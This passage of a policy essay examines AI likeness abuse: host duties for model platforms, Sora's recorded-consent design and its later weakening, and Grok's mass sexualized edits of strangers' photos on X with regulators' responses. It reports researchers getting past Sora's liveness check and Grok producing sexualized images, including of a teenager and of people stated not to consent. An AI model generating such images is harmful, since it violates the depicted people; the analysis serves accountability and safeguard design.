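The practical case for putting duties on hosts is that there are few of them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that millions of people use AI models and thousands modify them, but only tens of platforms distribute them. It also found that a small number of models produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI video, and that variants of those models spread mainly through a few sites. Hassan's letter cites a legal argument by Chau and He that whoever controls the infrastructure should take reasonable steps when they learn of harmful activity. Under that standard, Hugging Face had a duty to act on the openly labeled adapters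 by July 2025 at the latest.

Hosts can scan files and code, require people to request access to a model, or remove it. None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded, and the volunteers who rebuilt part of Civitai's collection showed how quickly a model deleted from one site can be uploaded to another. Still, those copies were useful to strangers only because the volunteers also maintained an index. Each removal makes the files harder to find for people outside such groups.

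Models are harder to scan than pictures because a moderator can't see what a model can produce without running it. Gorwa and Veale (2023) treat the content inside models as one reason moderating them is so difficult. Sometimes the host must not run the model, because the test itself could create sexual images of children. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to examine a model's weights and inner workings for signs of such training material without generating any images. These methods still need controlled experiments, so laws should not yet assume that hosts can use them reliably.

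Heavy duties would also affect people whose work has nothing to do with likenesses. In *Open source AI project*, a publication of the French data protection authority, Berkouk and Charles (2025) credit the free exchange of models and datasets with some of AI's greatest successes, but warn that personal data becomes hard to trace as others adapt and re-share them. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.5 million Spaces would take one person more than 60 working years. A host that faced large fines for anything it missed might stop accepting image models from unknown researchers, including those who study how to detect deepfakes. Hugging Face can afford more than a university that runs its own server, since Transformer reported that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

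Letting Hugging Face decide which models to remove also carries a political risk. In 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the company had treated models of the two leaders differently, weeks after it confirmed that China had blocked its site. A duty to remove every model of a real person would make it much easier for governments to demand the deletion of satire than a duty limited to sexual material made without consent.

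These objections apply mostly to stored files. They are a good reason to limit the duty there to files whose names, descriptions or examples show a prohibited purpose, and to exact copies of files the host has already removed. The objections are weaker for Spaces, where the host supplies the computers and can set conditions for using them. The difference matters most for general editing models, which can be used to restore a grandparent's portrait or to undress a classmate. Deleting all of them would remove seven of the nine leading models AI Forensics tested. Hugging Face could instead keep the files available for research and refuse to run them in a public Space without a filter. People with a powerful computer and some skill could still misuse the files, but those with only a browser and a photo would have to find another service.

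## Sora: consent recorded on camera and identity checks

A company that runs its own model can ask a person's permission before the model depicts them, which a site hosting other people's files can't easily do. OpenAI tried this in Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos with sound, which it launched in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves in the app and chose who else could use their likeness.

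OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. Its design is still worth studying because it gave the depicted person unusual control, and because OpenAI later accepted much weaker evidence of consent in the same app.

### From recording to revocation

OpenAI first called a recorded likeness a "cameo" and later a "character", a term that also covered users' pets and favorite objects. To make one, a user read a short string of numbers aloud, turned their head in various directions and recorded a voice sample, according to an NDTV guide. Android Authority's *I scanned my face in ChatGPT's new Sora app* (2025) reported that the scan took less than ten seconds.

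Sora used the recording to reproduce the person's face and voice, and the recording also served as a liveness check. If the numbers change with each attempt, an old interview clip won't contain the right ones. Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI used the numbers to confirm that a person had opted in, and that the app at launch refused to make a video from a photo of anyone who had not.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), that the recording would "verify your identity and capture your likeness". "Identity" overstates what was verified, because the announcement mentions no comparison with a passport or any other record of who the person is. At best, the check showed that the owner of a face was present and willing to record it. That is enough for most purposes, since people shouldn't need to prove their name to permit the use of their own face.

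The user then chose who could put the character in a video. OpenAI's *Characters* page lists four settings: only me, people I approve, mutual followers, and everyone. 9to5Mac reported that users at first had almost no control over what other people did with their likeness once those people had permission to use it. Within a week, a stream of offensive and defamatory videos forced OpenAI to add controls, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025).

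Owners could now write instructions for their character, such as never showing it in political content. OpenAI later added a "strict mode" for requests from people the owner did not follow. This mode limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to the person's appearance, and aimed to keep traits such as religion and gender presentation consistent.

These settings only partly solve the scope problem that Pistilli and Trevelin describe. An owner can rule out politics in advance but can't list every scene they would hate. The problem is greatest for people who choose "everyone", as some influencers did. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami Law Review article, gives the example of Jake Paul, who declared himself the first celebrity to offer his likeness this way. The article argues that such use blurs the line between endorsement, parody and commerce.

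Sora also let people act after someone had used their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the app notified them. Character owners could see and delete any video containing their character, including other people's unpublished drafts. Nobody could download a draft that contained someone else's character. Creators lost some privacy, because a friend could see a joke before it was finished, but the depicted person could find an abusive video before its maker published it. Ordinary image generators don't let people see what strangers make from their photos.

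An owner could also revoke access to the character at any time. OpenAI describes revoking access and removing existing videos as separate actions. OpenAI could enforce revocation because it ran the model and held the recorded likeness, but neither action could affect a video that someone had already copied to another site. Published videos with a character carried a watermark, from which viewers could recognize a clip as synthetic.

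### When the wrong person passes the check

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past Sora's protection against impersonation within 24 hours. In *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME that the company's researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system for the purpose and that it was continually strengthening the app. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, thought "any smart 10th grader" could find the necessary tools.

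Colman's company profits when people worry about deepfakes, and Ostrovsky does not report how many people the researchers tried to impersonate. All the targets also had plenty of footage online. A stranger with two photos of a private person would have had less material, though a former partner may have hours of video. The result shows that the check could fail against people with the right skills, but not how often ordinary users got through. Liveness checks are likely to get harder for defenders because they have to distinguish real people from synthetic ones, which keep improving.

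An impostor who passes the camera check may do more damage than one who falsely ticks a consent box, because the service then holds what looks like good evidence that the real person agreed. The impostor's account also controls the character, so the impostor receives the notifications, sees the drafts and decides who may use the face, while the real person may not know that the character exists. A service with a camera check therefore still needs a fast complaint process for people who have no account.

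Sora also had filters on what a video could show, even if the person in it had consented. OpenAI tested these filters by running thousands of prompts designed to provoke violations through a version of the model that does not refuse, then checking whether the filters caught the resulting videos. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, for sexual content that used a likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones.

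The output check would miss about 16 of every 1,000 unsafe test videos and wrongly block about 24 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Prompt filters would have stopped some of the unsafe requests earlier. The figures come from deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how common abuse was in the app. They also measure only the content of the videos. The system card has no figure for how often someone passed the recording step by posing as another person.

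### Other people's photos and a ticked box

At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of real people, except users who had recorded a cameo, and restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people. It had a stricter rule for outside developers using the model in their own software through its API, stating in the API guide that they could not generate real people at all.

The app's rule had become much weaker by 23 March 2026, when OpenAI published *Creating with Sora safely*. Users could now upload photos of other people and turn them into videos after attesting that they had those people's consent and the rights to the photos. The people depicted did not have to record anything.

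OpenAI's stated reason was to let people make videos from photos of family and friends. That aim is reasonable, since a grandmother may love an animated version of her wedding photo but not want to install an app, scan her face and manage permissions. To compensate for the weaker evidence of consent, OpenAI applied stricter content filters to uploaded photos than to characters, and even stricter filters if the person looked young. Videos made from photos of people always carried a watermark when users shared them.

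Pairing strict filters with weak proof of consent makes sense when the danger is an intimate image, because software can recognize nudity. Filters help much less with a false scene that looks ordinary. A video of a former partner drunk at work, or apologizing for something they never did, may contain nothing that a filter would recognize as harmful. The depicted person would know the scene was false, but the March rule gave that person no role. OpenAI promised that owners of characters could see drafts, delete videos and revoke access to their likeness. Someone who appeared only in an uploaded photo could report a video, but had to find it first.

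There was little time to learn how well this compromise worked, because OpenAI announced the app's closure the next day.

### Performers who had not opted in

The actor Bryan Cranston discovered soon after the launch that users could generate his voice and face without his permission. He told SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI, Cranston, the union and three organizations representing talent agents issued a joint statement, which TheWrap covered in *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. SAG-AFTRA (2025) released the full text, in which OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

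The statement maintains that OpenAI had required people to opt in from the start. The system card from launch day supports this for living people, since its written rule excluded anyone who had not recorded a cameo. The failure was in enforcement. Cranston's case also reveals a limit of any camera check. A model can presumably reproduce a famous actor because its training material contained him, so a user needs neither a recording nor a photo. The consent feature then never comes into play, and protection depends on filters that recognize the name, the face or the voice. (How services should treat living public figures is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

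The statement doesn't show how much the safeguards improved, but it did settle, at least in principle, who should have to act first. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, argued that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. That is a strong argument against requiring people to object to each misuse, especially since most people, unlike Cranston, have no union or talent agency to act for them.

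### The dead

OpenAI could ask living people to record themselves, but it had no such option for the dead. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and many others. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) described some that showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or saying racist things. King's daughter Bernice called the use of his image "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune (2025). Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams.

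On 16 October 2025, after King's estate complained, OpenAI and the estate announced that the app would block videos of him. OpenAI said that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. CP24 (2025) reported that representatives of a dead person could now ask the company to stop others from using that person's likeness. OpenAI therefore allowed depictions of dead people until someone objected, whereas it required living people to agree first.

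The boundaries of this right to object were unclear. RMIT reported that OpenAI had described it as applying to the "recently deceased", yet King died in 1968. California gives a public figure's heirs rights in their likeness for 70 years after death, which for someone who died in 1968 would last until 2038. In November 2025 Android Authority's reviewer could still generate the painter Bob Ross, who died in 1995, and found that the app allowed historical figures "with few exceptions".

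OpenAI had a point about free speech, since historians, filmmakers and satirists portray the dead without asking their families, and an estate with a veto could license flattering advertisements while refusing critical documentaries. But the King videos that led to the complaint were not borderline cases. OpenAI could have refused to make realistic footage of any historical figure committing invented crimes or using racist language, without waiting for an estate to ask. That rule would have blocked some satire, but it would also have protected people whose families did not know about the app or had no lawyer.

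The March 2026 rule required users to attest that everyone in a photo had consented, which nobody could truthfully do for a private person who had died, such as a grandfather. A service that wants honest answers should let users state that the person has died and describe their relationship to that person. It could then apply the same strict filters and remove the video if another close relative objects.

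### The closure and what followed

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The company wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted that the app had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, but the reasons OpenAI gave were commercial. The closure is therefore poor evidence for or against OpenAI's approach to consent.

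The app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API. OpenAI also dropped plans for video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). No direct successor has appeared. In November 2026, the old launch page still described Sora as unavailable and directed visitors to image creation in ChatGPT.

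Sora may return as a professional film tool. The Information reported on the idea in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* in October 2026. According to a Chinese account of that story, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a startup that would sell it. The startup's founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The parties had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights.

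OpenAI has promised to delete users' Sora data permanently after any final export period. That promise should cover the recorded faces and voices. Consent to let friends use a likeness in one company's social app does not cover its use in another company's film tool. If Sora returns under a new operator with a likeness feature, that operator should ask for new recordings.

Deleting the data does not remove videos that have already left the app. Field (2026) covered the closure for The Verge in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary highlights civil society groups' complaint that the closure offered no redress for harm already done.

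### What other services ask for

Sora captured a person's likeness and that person's permission in one step. Many portrait and fine-tuning services instead train on photos the user supplies and rely on terms of use in which the user promises to have permission. Requiring the user to attest to having permission makes that promise more visible but adds no evidence from the person depicted.

Meta's selfie capture works more like Sora. The user photographs their own face inside the app, and the generator uses those photos. This limits the feature mainly to self-portraits, though that limit depends on how well the app can tell a live face from a picture of one.

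Companies that sell avatars, synthetic presenters that speak whatever text a customer types, ask for a recorded statement of consent. Synthesia and HeyGen do this, and Microsoft publishes its process in some detail. A customer applies for access, finds a performer and records the performer giving permission. Microsoft then checks that the performer's words match a set script acknowledging the use of their image and voice. A video avatar also needs at least ten minutes of footage, which would be hard to get without the performer's cooperation unless it already existed. A photo avatar needs only one picture. Microsoft tells customers to get the consent of any real person in it, and limits access to customers it approves.

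The script can also define what the performer has agreed to. Microsoft uses different wording for an avatar alone and for one that includes a copy of the performer's voice. Vyond, which makes business video software, has the person state that colleagues may share the avatar and use it to create videos on the person's behalf. Vyond will not process a request if the statement is missing or incomplete.

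Someone can read a consent script correctly without being the person in the training material. For custom voices, Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* describes software that must match the voice in the consent recording to the voice in the training data before a customer can start training. The company's current instructions for its personal voice feature include the same kind of check. A portrait service could likewise compare the face in the consent recording with the face in the training images.

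The table compares the evidence each design provides, assuming that nobody defeats its technical checks.

| Design | Is the person agreeing the one depicted? | Is that person present? | Is there agreement? | Does it cover this use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use or attestation | Unknown | Unknown | Only the user's word | Only the user's word |
| Selfie capture | Yes | Yes, with a liveness check | Yes, for the user's own requests | The user decides each time |
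| Sora character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through permissions and written limits |
| Recorded statement with a script check | Unknown | Someone was present at the recording | Yes, from whoever speaks | Partly, if the script names the use |
| Recorded statement matched to the training material | Yes | The person was present at the recording | Yes | Partly, if the script names the use |

None of these designs fully establishes that a person agreed to a particular picture. To do that, a service has to show the person the request or the result, or compare the request with detailed conditions, as in Ren's test of written licenses. Sora came closest because owners could see drafts, but only after the model had made them.

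### Fifteen photos of a former partner

Suppose a man uploads 15 photos of his ex-girlfriend to a portrait service without her knowledge, ticks the box stating that she has agreed, and asks for an adapter trained on her likeness.

A service that relies on attestation will train the adapter for any user who ticks the box, so the box stops only users who are unwilling to lie. It still has some value, because a false statement gives the service a clear reason to close the user's account if the person depicted complains. But the user may have downloaded the adapter before that person finds out. A nudity filter could block intimate images on the service's own generator, but it wouldn't affect what the user does with the adapter at home.

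He can't use the photos with selfie capture, because the app accepts only a face in front of its camera. Sora's original design would also have blocked him, unless he could impersonate her well enough to pass the liveness check. Under the March 2026 rule, however, Sora would have accepted one of the photos with the same false tick, subject to its filters.

If the service checked only that the recorded statement matched the script, he could ask any willing woman to read it. To prevent this, the service would compare the face in the recording with the face in each of the 15 photos and refuse to train unless they all belonged to the same person. It should check all 15 because he could otherwise get past the check by mixing in photos of his accomplice.

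This is verification, so it produces far fewer wrong matches than the search through thousands of faces in the Civitai example. At the same false match rate, an accomplice would have a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching one photo of the former partner. The chance would be at most 15 in a million if the service accepted a match with any of the 15 photos, and at most one in a million if it required all of them to match. These figures assume that the accomplice is a random stranger, and the former partner's sister would be far more likely to pass.

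The system will also reject some honest people, especially if their photos are old or blurred. If it rejected one in a hundred of them, 1,000 out of every 100,000 would need a second attempt or a human reviewer.

The example becomes harder if she agreed while they were together. He was then telling the truth when he ticked the box, and her recorded statement would match the photos, so only revoking her consent can help her now. In Sora she could have withdrawn his access, looked through his drafts and deleted them without contacting him. A portrait service could offer something similar if it kept the adapter on its own servers and let either of them switch it off.

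She may also have agreed because he was standing next to her and insisted, which no camera check can detect. The best protection available is a right to revoke consent privately, and it works only if she can use it safely.

### What verification costs

Every recorded check collects a person's face, and usually their voice, even if they only want to help a friend make a birthday card. A later section covers the laws on such biometric data. A service can reduce the risk by comparing the recording with the photos, keeping a record that they matched, and deleting the face data it used for the comparison. To let people revoke permission, it must also keep a record of whose permission applies to which adapter, but that record can use an account or an email address instead of a legal name.

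Some experts would go further and require users to sign in with verified identification. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that this would make people more accountable, but acknowledged that it conflicts with the value people place on anonymity. A passport can identify the uploader, which helps the police after an offense, but it can't show that someone else in the photos agreed to their use. It makes more sense to require documents only in disputes, or when someone claims to represent a dead person's estate.

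Recording takes little effort for most people. Sora reached a million downloads in under five days, even though new users encountered the recording step when they joined. The download count doesn't measure how many people completed that step, and some can't. They may be unable to read numbers aloud or turn their head, or may not own a suitable phone (at launch, Sora's app ran only on iPhones). Services need to offer these people an alternative, such as a video call with a trained reviewer, which costs money.

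Getting consent from everyone in a group photo is the larger burden. A wedding photo of five adults would require five recordings, and one person who didn't respond would block the picture for everyone. A service can make this easier by sending each person a link to review the proposed use and record an answer without creating an account. That would still be too much to ask of someone who only wants a brighter background.

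The strength of the check should therefore depend on what the user receives. An adapter or a reusable character can put a person in any number of scenes, so the service should require a consent recording that matches the photos and provide a way to revoke consent. For an edit that puts a real person in an invented scene, an approval link is more suitable than a tick-box attestation. An attestation is proportionate for a single edit that leaves the person's body and actions unchanged. This is the weak point, because a user can upload the same photo again and ask for something worse. The service should therefore accept an attestation only if it examines every new request and refuses to undress anyone, whatever box the user has ticked.

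## Grok: editing photos of strangers without a consent check

Sora required people to record themselves before anyone could put them in a video. During the same winter, the social network X let anyone use its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos that strangers had posted, with no such step. Grok published the edited photos as replies. By one estimate, it made about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

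xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and also owned X at the time. People can use Grok on its own app and website, where the results are private unless they share them. They can also tag Grok's public account in a post on X. xAI's safeguards and the regulators' powers both differed between these two routes.

### From a trickle of requests to millions of images

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users of Grok's website make adult content, including full nudity. On X, requests for Grok's account to undress someone in a photo escalated through December, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 28 December the account posted an apology for generating sexualized images of two young girls, but the feature stayed on.

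Around then, Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 pictures posted by Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, about 14 times as many. The new button and Musk's post came so close together that nobody can tell how much each contributed to the increase.

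### Why the design invited abuse

Grok let users edit a photo of a person they had come across without uploading it as a reference image. The lack of an upload step removed the earliest point for a consent check, and X did not add one anywhere else.

Grok's account also posted its edited pictures as public replies, whereas an ordinary generator gives the picture to the user, who then decides whether to publish it. A woman could therefore find an altered version of her photo under her own post, where her followers could see it too. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote to the account on 5 January.

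*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by AI Forensics, was the first large analysis of these requests. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok's account. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for images, but the figures also cover other kinds, including factual questions, so the share of photo-edit requests made under another person's post could be different.

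In one case from that study, a teenager posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit, something like depicting her as a ballerina. Other users then requested sexualized images of her, and Grok complied without checking whether she had consented to anything beyond her own request.

X knew which account had posted the photo and which account wanted it changed, so it could have refused to alter a person's clothing or body unless the two matched. This simple check would have stopped the strangers in that thread. It would not have proved consent, since anyone can repost someone else's picture. It would also have refused a few harmless requests, such as a friend asking to see someone in a winter coat, but that seems a minor drawback.

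AI Forensics found that users did not have to trick Grok, because plain requests were enough. *Grok’d*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Those tools deliver their pictures in private, which may hide some abuse. Still, xAI seems to have invested little in prevention. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

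### How many images, and how many of children

The three largest published analyses covered slightly different days and counted different things.

| Study | Images examined | Method | Sexualized images | Images of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January, not a random sample | Google's Gemini model; 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing; 30 images showed young girls or women in minimal attire |
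| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models; a selection checked by hand | At least 41% showed sexualized women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | No separate estimate |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million from 29 December to 8 January | An AI tool; likely children checked by hand | 65%, or about 3 million | 101 images, or about 23,000 in total |

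The estimate of three million has little sampling error. The Center found 12,995 sexualized images in its random sample, which gives a 95% margin of error of about two-thirds of a percentage point, or 30,000 images. Errors by the software matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that really are sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the software catches. That score is compatible with a true total from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million.

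The estimate for children depends on only 101 pictures, so chance affects it more. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains that people reviewed the images the software had flagged as likely showing a child, to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. Any child the software missed would not be in the count. Vergnolle overstates the finding by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and the Center's definition of "sexualized" includes swimwear, so some of the pictures may have been legal.

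That definition also explains much of the gap between 65% and 41%. The Center counted men, women and children, and included any realistic picture of a person in underwear or a swimsuit. Conger and colleagues counted only women and describe their estimate as conservative.

None of the three totals measures consent. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so its total of three million may include invented people, users who asked for a picture of themselves, and photos that were already revealing. Copyleaks, a detection company, did try to count only nonconsensual images. It found roughly one a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. The Center's average for sexualized images of all kinds was much higher, at 190 a minute, partly because Copyleaks saw only some of the images and applied a narrower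 test.

Bouchaud found recognizable public figures in just 6% of the images. The rest probably showed ordinary users and minor influencers.

### What X changed and what testers then found

X's first step was to limit Grok's image features on the platform to paying subscribers on 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times). The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photos, and Grok's website still produced graphic images for free. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. Payment may make an abuser easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the person in the photo agreed.

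The second change came on 14 or 15 January; sources again differ on the date. X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any location. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

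In a new sample taken on 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of the images, down from about half. The sample was taken before or around the time of the announcement, so either X had already started to apply the new rule, or the paywall had changed who was asking and what they asked for. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

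The restriction on revealing clothing did not extend to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians or people who appeared to be minors. These conversations may not be typical of private use, but they show that the app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts as of 20 January. Indicator also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

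Blocking by country depends on where the user is, so a man in a country that permits such pictures could still make one of a woman whose country forbids them.

Later tests continued to find failures. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualized images even after users stated that the subjects had not consented. Ambiguous prompts could not explain this result, because the users had already provided the information a consent check is meant to obtain.

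In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit fakes of prominent women. xAI then removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hugging Face had responded to journalists in the same way. Days later, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research showing that users could still make fake nudes. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, according to a New York Times report cited in *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). These findings show that the safeguards remained incomplete, but not how often they failed, so the findings can't be compared with the percentages from January.

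### Investigations without a decision

The most drastic reactions came from Indonesia and Malaysia, which had both blocked Grok by 12 January. This stopped all lawful use as well as the abuse. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January.

The British communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal case under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, taken appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing illegal intimate images, and removed those images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order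 internet providers to block the site.

The case has moved slowly. On 17 February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In its latest step, on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, but X fixed this and Ofcom set that part aside without a finding. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the images that prompted the case, though it promised another update before the end of the year.

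The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The central question is whether X did this properly before deploying Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also required X to submit a separate risk report on Grok, and could accept binding promises instead of imposing a penalty (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Euronews, 2026).

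Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. That seems correct for Grok's account on X, since X built the button that invoked it. In July 2026 the EU accepted corrective measures from X, but these concerned an earlier fine of €120 million (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). On 3 December Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided. By then a separate EU ban on nudification tools, which a later section covers, was taking effect.

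### A chatbot that the British law did not reach

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the law if it talks only with its own user, doesn't search the web, and can't produce pornography. Even when the law covers a chatbot, it generally excludes pictures the chatbot makes without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them.

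Suppose a man asks for a picture of a colleague in transparent underwear. If he tags Grok on X, the picture appears as a reply, and X has duties to prevent and remove it. Those duties do not apply if he makes the same picture in a chatbot that has no way to share results and saves it to his phone. If the picture counts as pornographic, the service must check that he is an adult, but this check is meant to keep children from seeing pornography and does not protect the colleague.

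Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering a case about age checks. Creating such an image or asking for one became a crime on 6 February, under new offenses covered in a later section, but these did not extend Ofcom's power over the company.

EU law had a similar gap at the time. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps, and warned that stronger enforcement against X would leave the harmful functions available outside X. The most explicit images were coming from Grok's website and apps.

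Data protection law depends less on where the picture appears. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they built in adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody publishes the edited version, so the investigation could cover the private app, which Ofcom could not reach.

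### The free-speech reply

Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship. X also argued that the person who types the request is responsible. Musk wrote on 3 January that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. xAI's terms likewise make users responsible for what they generate. Vergnolle notes that the US administration has pressed Europe to scale back its enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

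Part of this argument is sound. Blocking a whole social network would silence millions of people who never edited a photo, and Ofcom acknowledges that such an order could affect freedom of expression. A joke picture of a minister in swimwear may be legitimate satire. Pursuing offenders can also work. CIR found that a few prolific accounts had posted a substantial part of the abuse it collected on 7 January, and that 20 of the worst had revealed at least part of their location. Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt report that police have arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. In July 2026, xAI sued one of its users.

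But satire accounts for little of what happened. Few of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures, and only about a third of those people were politicians. X also did more than carry other people's speech, because the company's own software made each picture and its own account posted it. A user who is refused a picture of a stranger in underwear can still say anything about her. Punishment comes too late for the person in the picture, because the picture has already spread.

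American courts may decide how much of the blame the company shares. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reported in November that several plaintiffs want to hold Grok's maker directly responsible, alleging that the chatbot turned photos of them as children into nudes.

### Pictures that are only slightly altered

*Subtlefakes* (Maiberg, August 2026) described a different kind of picture on X. Some are real photos of famous actresses on the red carpet, edited to make their dresses a little more revealing or to change the shape of their bodies. Others, such as selfies at the gym, are entirely generated. The actress Xochitl Gomez published an original photo, in which she looks over her shoulder in a parking lot and smiles, along with an altered version in which she is bending over.

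Viewers usually realize that a fake nude of a film star is fake, because they don't expect a star to release pornography through an anonymous account. They have no such clue when an edit only makes the star's dress slightly more revealing. Maiberg, who has reported on deepfakes since 2017, doubted that he would notice these edits while scrolling. Verified accounts post most of the pictures, and X pays such accounts when enough people see their posts. Maiberg saw many of these accounts, with millions of views between them, but did not count them systematically or establish which generators they used. His report is good evidence that the practice exists and can make money, but not that the accounts use Grok.

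A nudity filter wouldn't block these pictures, and most laws that apply only to sexually explicit images wouldn't cover them. X's January rule against "revealing clothing" goes further, but users had already found it easy to comply by asking for a leotard, and it doesn't cover a changed pose or a larger bust. AI Forensics had made a related objection in January, using the example of a photo edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The edit may reveal only her hair, but she may still experience it as a serious violation.

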